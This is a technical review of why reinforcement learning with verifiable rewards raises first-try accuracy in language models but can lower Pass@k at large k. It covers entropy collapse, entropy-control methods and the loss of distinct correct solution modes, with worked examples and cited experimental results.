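# Entropy collapse and diversity loss as an explanation for shrinking Pass@k under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

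## What Pass@k measures and how it can fall while accuracy rises

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. The model receives a reward only if its answer is correct, and training makes the rewarded responses more probable. After RLVR, a model solves more problems on the first try, but it often solves fewer than the base model (the model before RLVR) when each gets a few hundred tries per problem. Researchers measure this loss with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. Many attribute it to a loss of variety. They argue that training makes the model more certain of each next word, so its solutions become more alike and it stops solving problems that it used to solve only occasionally.

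### How RLVR changes a model

In each training step, the model samples a group of complete responses, or rollouts, to a problem. A checker compares each rollout's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against unit tests, and gives it a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages, numbers that set the direction and size of each rollout's update. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model generates the next group.

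Algorithms differ mostly in how they compute the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, compares a rollout with the others for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and G is the size of the group. If one rollout in eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If seven in eight are correct, each correct rollout gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. When all the rollouts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Every token in a rollout gets the rollout's advantage, and GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability.

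The formula depends only on correctness. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that a model gets the same score whether it always writes the same correct solution or spreads its responses over all the correct ones.

### Pass@k, coverage, token entropy and solution modes

Let p be the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. All k independent samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a benchmark of N problems it is the average:

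$$\text{Pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_x)^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, which RLVR maximises on its training problems. Because p can't be observed directly, the usual way to estimate Pass@k is to draw n samples for a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k from the n includes at least one correct sample. This chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, with one correct sample in four, the estimate of Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

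If k equals n, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise. The average is then the share of problems that the model solved at least once. This share is the model's coverage, which researchers measure with Pass@k at large k. Coverage depends on the number of attempts, since a model that keeps sampling will eventually solve any problem with p above zero.

Token entropy, also known as policy entropy, is the average uncertainty of the model about its next token. For a response y of T tokens to a problem x it is

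$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to token v after the text so far; one then averages over responses and problems. A position where two tokens are equally likely contributes 0.69, with natural logarithms. Where one of them has 99% of the probability, the contribution is 0.06. Entropy collapse is a fall of H to near zero during training.

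A solution mode is one distinct way to solve a problem correctly, regardless of how the model words it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) defines modes using a checker that maps every response either to failure or to a label. Two correct responses belong to the same mode exactly when they have the same label. What counts as distinct depends on the task. In graph colouring, each valid colouring is a mode, and in the number game Countdown, each different calculation that reaches the target is a mode.

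### The finding

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They also measured Pass@K and the accuracy of the most common answer among K samples, for a range of K. Reinforcement learning raised the majority-vote accuracy but not Pass@K. They inferred that training had promoted correct answers already present among the model's samples and had not improved its fundamental capabilities. The experiment differs from RLVR in that a learned reward model scored the rollouts instead of a checker, and the comparison was with an instruction-tuned model. They also did not report a fall in Pass@K.

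A year later, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that RL-trained models led at k = 1 but fell behind their base models at larger k. The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, against public versions trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Each model was sampled 128 times per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 times on the small competition sets AMC23 and AIME24. On every benchmark, the base models overtook the trained ones somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Code generation and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

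They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and keeping 821 problems for testing. The checkpoints show the two measures moving apart (all values in percent):

| Checkpoint | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
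| Step 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The final drop of 5.2 points on the test problems is a net loss of about 43 problems. Most of the drop came after step 150. The first 150 steps more than doubled test accuracy and lowered Pass@256 by 0.8 points, while the next 300 raised accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered Pass@256 by 4.4. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, using GRPO's step-150 checkpoint, three of the other five had a test Pass@256 equal to or slightly above the base model's. This suggests that the loss is small, and sometimes absent, early in training.

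The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME24 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On part of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved one problem that the base model didn't, but failed on four that the base model had solved. A wrong derivation can still end in the right number, which could inflate such counts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the GSM8K problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25.

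Other groups have seen this reversal. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500. Pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, while Pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%. The Pass@k curves from before and after training cross between k = 4 and k = 8. The researchers attribute the drop at large k to updates on problems that the model already solves.

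The published curves are weaker evidence than they look. Estimates of Pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore required joint statistical evidence that the trained model leads at some small k and trails at a larger one. One of nine public checkpoints narrowly met this standard, and none did after correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. Coverage may still have fallen, since a real loss can be too small to detect on the 1,000 problems in Yang's test. Limits on response length also distort the comparison, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out in 30.6% of its samples, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

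On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two trained 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model in Pass@k, starting somewhere between k = 11 and k = 63. The data did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. Yang also trained a single 1.5-billion-parameter base model with GRPO in four configurations and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model near k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. The effect therefore occurs under controlled conditions, but not in every trained model.

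### Why Pass@k depends on p alone

The expression 1 − (1 − p)^k depends only on p, the probability that a single sample is correct, and not on how varied the correct samples are. For example, suppose a graph has six valid colourings. One model produces each of them with probability 0.1, and another produces only one of them, with probability 0.6. Eight samples from the first model contain 3.4 different valid colourings on average, and eight from the second contain one. Yet p is 0.6 for both models, so their Pass@k is identical at every k. d'Aliberti and colleagues write the same formula with p as the total probability of all correct modes, so the way that total is divided among the modes does not affect the result.

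Pass@k rises with p on each problem, so even if solutions become narrower, Pass@k cannot fall at any k unless p falls on some problem. Accuracy can still rise when that happens. For example, on an invented benchmark of two problems, the base model solves the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.0005.

| k | Base model | Trained model |
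|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 50.1% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 51.6% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 56.0% |

At k = 1, the gain of 0.35 on the first problem far outweighs the loss of about 0.02 on the second. At k = 256, both models are practically certain to solve the first problem, so only the second separates them. The base model solves it with probability 99.4% and the trained model with probability 12%. The trained model would need about 10,300 samples to match the base model's 256-sample result on that problem. If p on the first problem had instead halved from 0.6 to 0.3, Pass@256 would not have changed visibly, because Pass@k at large k responds almost only to changes in small probabilities.

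Real models show splits of this kind. Yang found two AIME 2024 problems that one base model solved equally often, in 14 of 128 samples each. After RLVR, the model solved one in 105 of 128 samples and the other in none. Of the problems that the base models had solved, 2% to 3% dropped to zero successes. These problems accounted for the whole Pass@k deficit at large k, while hard problems became easier on average.

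RLVR rewards only success, but it can still lower p on some problems because all problems share one set of model parameters. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as a mixture of strategies that it applies to every problem. The strategies' weights sum to one, and training moves weight towards those that succeed most often on average. If each strategy is the only one that can solve certain problems, every update that raises Pass@1 must lower p on at least one problem. If each problem had its own mixture, idealised training would never lower p. The unavoidable drop in p also depends on the assumption of exclusive strategies, because if one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem, moving weight to it doesn't lower p on any of them.

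### The explanation as three claims

The common explanation of shrinking Pass@k is a chain of three claims:

1. RLVR lowers token entropy.
2. Lower token entropy means fewer distinct solutions.
3. Fewer distinct solutions means that the model no longer solves the problems it used to solve rarely.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites a growing body of research that has measured a substantial drop in entropy during RLVR, to a markedly low level. Cui and colleagues propose a theory of this drop in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025).

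Lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean fewer distinct solutions, because H also includes uncertainty about wording. For example, uncertainty about whether to write "so" or "thus" raises H but has no bearing on how the model solves a problem. Distinct solutions therefore have to be inferred from entropy, even under the common view, reported in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), that entropy collapse leaves a model stuck with a low-diversity policy.

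The last step matters most because it moves from variety within a problem to success across problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes training that improves the first sample while erasing rare correct modes. Erasing a mode lowers p only if its probability goes to wrong answers; if it goes to another correct solution of the same problem, Pass@k doesn't change. The field's terminology tends to hide this distinction. Strictly, diversity collapse means that correct responses concentrate on few solution modes, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues, among others, use the term for the fall in Pass@k itself, which makes the last step true by definition.

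Each claim also suggests a remedy. Training could keep entropy up, reward variety among correct solutions, or use Pass@k itself as the reward, as Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) do in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*.

Yue and colleagues made a first attempt to test the role of entropy by increasing a trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its next-token distributions, until its entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On AMC23, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Its Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. They concluded that lower entropy contributes to the drop in Pass@k but cannot account for all of it. Because they changed entropy only during sampling, after training had settled which solutions were probable, they did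 not test what would happen if entropy stayed high during training.

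## Entropy: why it falls in training and what controlling it achieves

Several groups have gone further than Yue and colleagues by keeping entropy high during training, mostly hoping to improve accuracy. Their work explains fairly well why entropy falls, but few measured Pass@k, and even fewer compared it with the base model's.

### Entropy loss and accuracy gain

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code without intervening to maintain entropy. In every run, token entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, 94% of the entropy loss and 93% of the accuracy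 gain had occurred, so the last two thirds of training improved accuracy little.

Plotted against each other, accuracy R and entropy H lay close to a curve with two fitted constants, a and b:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

At zero entropy, e^H is 1 and R equals b − a. Entropy cannot go below zero, so Cui and colleagues treat b − a as a ceiling on accuracy. If, for example, a is 0.3 and b is 0.8, accuracy is 30.5% at an entropy of 0.5, 46.8% at 0.1, and 50% at zero, so a model whose entropy has fallen to 0.1 can gain only about three more percentage points.

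Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve for a given model, but different training data changed it.

A close fit doesn't show that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then slowly during training, so a smooth curve can link them even if neither causes the other. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation is not universal, because studies with other models, or with training data the model had not generated itself, found different entropy patterns.

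Jin, Gao and colleagues provide a counterexample in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B while steering its entropy back towards 0.37, its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% under ordinary GRPO, where entropy had collapsed to 0.02. On their five mathematics benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. If accuracy consistently rose as entropy fell, the correlation would be near −1.

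The ceiling is in any case a ceiling on Pass@1, not on coverage.

### Why an update changes entropy

A language model computes a score z(a), called a logit, for every possible next token a, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z(a)}}{\sum_b e^{z(b)}}$$

Suppose that an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(a). The probability of token a then changes by about π(a)(Δz(a) − m), where m is the average of Δz weighted by the probabilities. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than this average. Inserting these changes into the formula for entropy gives

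$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\Delta z(a)-m\big)\log\pi(a) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta z(a)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when the logits of already probable tokens rise more than those of improbable ones, and entropy then falls.

How Δz depends on the advantage A(a) varies with the algorithm. Under the natural policy gradient, which limits each step by how much it changes the model's output distribution, Δz(a) is the learning rate η times the advantage, so

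$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

In a simple example, a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.802 nats. One token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The advantage is the reward minus the average reward, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Rewarded token | Advantages of the three tokens | Covariance | Change in entropy |
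|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.7 | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.312 | −0.031 |
| Probability 0.2 | −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | −0.162 | +0.016 |
| Probability 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | −0.150 | +0.015 |

Rewarding the common token concentrates the distribution further, while rewarding either of the others spreads it out. The threshold between these effects is a token probability of e^(−H), which is 0.45 here. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each advantage by the token's probability. In this example, that doesn't alter the signs of the entropy changes, but it shrinks them to −0.010 for the most common token and +0.003 for the rarest.

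Entropy therefore falls during RLVR if the model's probable choices tend to be the correct ones. The derivation assumes that every logit is a separate parameter, which is false for a real network, so Cui and colleagues tested the result on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single choice. The measured covariance and the drop in entropy followed very similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness.

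### Why the decreases win

Entropy falls under GRPO even though the advantages in each group add up to zero. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove, without assuming separate logits, that a rollout with a positive advantage lowers entropy and one with a negative advantage raises it, provided that the model gave the rollout a high enough probability. The effect grows with that probability. In their training runs on Qwen3-4B-Base, correct rollouts were consistently more probable than wrong ones, so the decreases in entropy outweighed the increases.

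Jin and colleagues tested the effects of positive and negative advantages on entropy separately. When they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, entropy ended at 0.015, the lowest of all their runs. When they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages, it ended at 0.88. These results fit the covariance formula. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy, but a model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, and rewarding those lowers entropy.

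Part of the fall in entropy comes from clipping and is unrelated to correctness. GRPO computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the rollout. By default, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once it drops below 0.8. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens that hit either limit were rarer than average. In their analysis, the upper limit lowers entropy by stopping rare tokens from becoming more common, and the lower limit raises it by stopping them from becoming rarer.

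To isolate this effect, Park and colleagues replaced the reward with a coin flip, which contains no information and would have zero average effect on the model without the limits. With both limits at their defaults, entropy still fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The limits are not the whole cause, however, because with real rewards entropy fell even after they removed the upper limit and left the lower one at its default.

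Other training choices also affect entropy. Jin and colleagues found that updating the model four times on each batch of rollouts, instead of once, reduced final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Training on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 reduced it to 0.024. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the numerical precision of the training software as another factor.

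### Entropy bonuses, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

The traditional way to keep entropy up in reinforcement learning is to add a bonus, αH, to the training objective, where H is the entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. Cui and colleagues found α hard to tune. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

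Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, attributes the weak results of entropy bonuses to the enormous number of possible responses, very few of which are good. A bonus that rewards uncertainty over the whole vocabulary mostly encourages useless tokens. Shen's alternative computes entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusts the bonus's coefficient automatically. It outperformed the baselines on several mathematics benchmarks.

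Cui and colleagues instead targeted the tokens responsible for the fall. For each of the N tokens in a batch, they compute its contribution to the covariance:

$$c_i = \big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\,\big(A_i-\overline{A}\big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. A few tokens dominate. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average of c was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. The two methods treat such tokens differently:

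1. Clip-Cov collects the tokens whose c lies between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update.
2. KL-Cov ranks all tokens by c and takes the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model, or the top 0.02% for the 32-billion one. These tokens stay in the update, but with a penalty that grows as their probabilities move away from those at the time of sampling.

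After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it stayed more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The table gives average scores, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks. Clip-Higher, an earlier method, raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

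These scores are all accuracies, averaged over 32 samples per problem on the AIME and AMC sets and taken on the other benchmarks from a single response in which the model always chose its most probable token. None of them is a Pass@k with k above 1, so the gains do not show that the methods preserve coverage. Cui and colleagues could raise or lower entropy by tuning the two methods, but they observed no relationship between the resulting entropy and performance. Researchers still disagree on whether training should raise or lower entropy, according to *Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training*, which proposes that the answer depends on how much the distributions of correct and wrong samples differ.

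Higher entropy goes with more varied text. In an earlier version of their study, Jin and colleagues trained with four entropy coefficients, one of them negative, and tracked the share of distinct word sequences in the model's responses to AIME 2024 problems. The correlation between this share and entropy averaged 0.87. This measure also counts two wordings of the same solution as variety, so it doesn't show whether the number of solution modes changed.

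### Entropy control tested on Pass@k

Park and colleagues controlled entropy by adjusting the limits on the probability ratio. When training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, they removed the upper limit and raised the lower one from 0.8 to 0.85, which kept entropy from collapsing or exploding. Pass@8 held steady during this training, whereas it declined with the default limits, and accuracy was about the same in both cases. On the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suitable limits improved both accuracy and Pass@32 on AMC and MATH-500.

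These curves start from the model before RLVR, so they include a comparison with it, but only for k up to 32 and for models that had already been instruction-tuned. The results show that entropy control can prevent an early decline in Pass@k, but they do not show what happens at large k.

Li and colleagues' method, Entrocraft, controls entropy by discarding rollouts. If entropy is below a target range before an update, it drops the rollouts with positive advantages, and if entropy is above the range, it drops those with negative advantages. A fixed target of 0.5 became unstable after about 200,000 training samples, because by then the model made too few mistakes to supply rollouts with negative advantages. A range that declined steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 worked best.

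On Qwen3-4B-Base, Entrocraft averaged 53.5% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.2% for GRPO, and its Pass@32 was 78.2%, compared with 74.0%. On AIME 2025, its Pass@32 was 46.7%, compared with GRPO's 40.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30. That is a relative gain of 17%, far below the 50% that the paper's introduction reports for the same measure. The benchmark results compare Entrocraft with GRPO, with a related algorithm and with other entropy methods, but not with the base model. They therefore show an improvement over ordinary RLVR at k = 32, but not whether Entrocraft recovers what the base model could do.

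The most direct evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who measured Pass@64 for the base model as well. They sampled every model at temperature 1. They used four updates per batch in training unless the table lists a different number. All values except entropy are percentages.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy | Accuracy, five maths sets | Pass@64, five maths sets | Pass@64, MATH500 | Pass@64, Minerva | Pass@64, IF-Eval |
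|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 95.6 | 60.3 | 80.5 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 55.5 | 70.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 96.8 | 64.3 | 72.9 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 94.2 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 95.8 | 62.5 | 69.1 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 93.6 | 61.0 | 68.4 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 92.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 |
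| Zero or negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 96.0 | 64.0 | 62.1 |

Ordinary GRPO already beats the base model on the mathematics average, so there is no loss there for entropy control to repair. But most of that lead comes from AIME 2025, where GRPO solved 17 of the 30 problems and the base model solved 10. Jin and colleagues also used this set to choose which checkpoint to evaluate. On the much larger MATH500 and Minerva sets, GRPO fell 4.8 points behind the base model. All the entropy methods closed the gap on Minerva. Clip-Cov also closed the gap on MATH500, but Clip-Higher, KL-Cov and the adaptive bonus closed only part of it.

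This supports a role for entropy, or at least for whatever the entropy methods change, but the level of entropy predicts Pass@64 poorly. GRPO with one update per batch had lower entropy than any of the entropy methods in the table, yet it had the highest Pass@64 on MATH500 and Minerva. The adaptive bonus kept entropy more than twice as high as GRPO with one update per batch, but its Pass@64 on MATH500 was below the base model's. Jin and colleagues found rank correlations between entropy and Pass@64 of 0.13 to 0.59 on the mathematics benchmarks, so the two tend to rise together, but loosely.

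Results for a single method also vary between studies. Clip-Cov had the highest average Pass@64 in the table above, but in the tests by Li and colleagues it reduced average Pass@32 from 74.0% to 71.7%. Much of that drop comes from two problems on AIME 2025 and one on AMC, so the drop could be due to chance.

On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format, every trained model scored at least seven points below the base model, and all the entropy methods scored lower than ordinary GRPO. The run with the highest entropy lost the most, 18 points. Training used only mathematics problems, so this loss may have a different cause from the one on MATH500, but keeping entropy high did not prevent it.

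## Diversity of correct solutions: how it is lost and how it differs from entropy

Entropy control only partly restores Pass@k, possibly because entropy is a poor proxy for the variety of correct solutions. In the common explanation, falling entropy reduces this variety, which in turn lowers Pass@k. The variety does shrink under RLVR, but the most developed account of how it shrinks starts with the reward, which is the same for every correct response, rather than with entropy.

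### How a small lead grows

Lochab and colleagues break the process into four steps:

1. Every correct response earns a reward of 1, so the objective does not favour keeping two solutions over keeping one.
2. The model generates its own training data. In a group of G rollouts, a solution with probability π appears Gπ times on average.
3. All correct rollouts in a group have the same advantage, A⁺. A solution that appears three times therefore gets three times the push of one that appears once.
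4. A solution with a probability far below 1/G is usually absent from the group. It then gets no push and loses probability to the solutions that are present.

For two correct solutions, y₁ and y₂, the expected change in their log odds in one update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A^{+}G\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate. This is positive whenever y₁ is already more probable, and it increases as the gap widens.

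Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.30, another 0.10, and a single wrong answer 0.60. If training applies the average update in small steps until accuracy reaches 97%, the probabilities become 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03. The odds between the two correct solutions rise from 3:1 to 14:1. The rarer one is now less probable than before training, although it earned the full reward every time it appeared.

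Lochab and colleagues observed the same process in a simulation with three correct outputs. GRPO concentrated probability on whichever output was most probable at the start. When all three started equally probable, chance differences in sampling determined which one it concentrated on.

Whether the lead grows depends on the update rule. The natural policy gradient raises the logits of equally rewarded outputs by equal amounts, so the odds in the example would stay at 3:1. Real networks match neither idealisation, because different solutions share parameters.

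This process cannot lower Pass@k by itself. In the example, the total probability of a correct response rises from 0.40 to 0.97, so Pass@k rises at every k. Lochab and colleagues offer the process as the explanation for falling Pass@k, but this explanation works only if problems are also linked, for example by the shared strategies in Liu's mixture model.

### Counting the modes that remain

To measure the loss in real models, d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of five tasks whose checkers identify an answer's solution mode as well as whether it is correct. Two of the tasks are graph colouring and Countdown. In a third, the model writes a one-line Python function that returns, for each of four given numbers, a divisor other than 1 and the number itself. Functions that return the same list of divisors belong to the same mode, even if they are written differently. For the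 numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. The other two tasks are choosing ingredients within nutritional limits and solving equations with a menu of algebraic steps.

Their measure of variety is pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

$$\text{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that belong to mode c. PCMD is the probability that two correct responses belong to different modes. It is 0 if all correct responses share one mode and 1 − 1/m if they spread evenly over m modes. The quantity 1/(1 − PCMD) gives an effective number of modes.

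PCMD is computed only from correct responses, whereas Pass@8 depends only on how often the model is correct, so the two can move in opposite directions. In the example with two correct solutions, PCMD falls from 0.38 to 0.12 while Pass@8 rises from 98.3% to almost 100%. Counting the different correct solutions in eight samples would hide most of the narrowing. That count falls only from 1.51 to 1.41 because more of the samples are correct when accuracy is higher.

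d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with GRPO and two related algorithms, which gave 15 comparisons with the model before training. PCMD fell in 14 of them. On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, it did so on as few as 22. The training prompts asked for answers without written reasoning, so these figures may not carry over to models that reason at length.

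Frontier models come close to a single mode even when they reason. On a harder set of graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but eight responses to the same problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. On the Python task, about 500 responses per problem covered between one and four of several hundred modes. All seven frontier models had fewer than 1.5 effective modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues could not compare these models with their base models, so the low diversity may have causes other than RLVR. It also reduces coverage by almost nothing here, since the models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly.

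### Where in a response the alternatives disappear

Countdown allows a more detailed analysis because a solver can list every valid expression for a problem. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, grouped these expressions by their opening (the first number and operator). They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an algorithm that estimates advantages with a learned value model, and also tested public checkpoints from a GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version. The last column of the table gives the average share of a problem's valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples. All values are percentages.

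| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format, so Zhou and Li measured losses relative to early checkpoints. The final PPO model scores better than its base model on every measure in the table. The experiment therefore shows how a model narrows during training, but it does not show a loss relative to the base model.

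Solution diversity and Pass@k fell largely on different problems. On the 58 problems that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of valid solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%, yet Pass@64 rose from 96.0% to 97.1%. The loss in coverage came from 33 other problems, which the final model never solved, even with 2,048 samples each. On those problems, none of its 320 standard samples contained a readable answer, so failing to finish or format an answer may explain part of the loss. Even without a hint, restarting the model after a failed attempt produced a correct answer in 11.7% of cases.

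Zhou and Li located the narrowing within a response by comparing the probabilities that early and late checkpoints assigned to solutions written by the solver. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less probable on average, while later tokens became only 1.3 times less probable. The GRPO run showed the same imbalance.

The trained model could often finish solutions that it no longer started. When Zhou and Li began its response with an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the final PPO model completed a valid solution with that opening in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% without the opening. The step-50 model succeeded in 11.3% of attempts when given the same openings. For the late GRPO model, an opening raised the rate from 10.4% to 18.8%. In the PPO run, 28 openings that the step-50 model used regularly never appeared in 320 samples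 at step 275. Given one of these, the final model succeeded in 52.9% of attempts. On a more varied set of 276 unused openings, it succeeded in only 8.7%, so it could not reliably finish a solution from every unused opening.

Using an earlier checkpoint can recover some of these routes. Zhou and Li blended layers 20 to 28 of the final PPO model with the step-50 weights and tested the result on 100 problems with 64 samples each. The share of valid solutions found rose from 11.1% to 15.2%, and Pass@1 did not fall. Taking half the samples from each checkpoint raised the share to 21.1% but cut Pass@1 from 27.8% to 16.1%. Asking the model for a different method added only 1.4 points.

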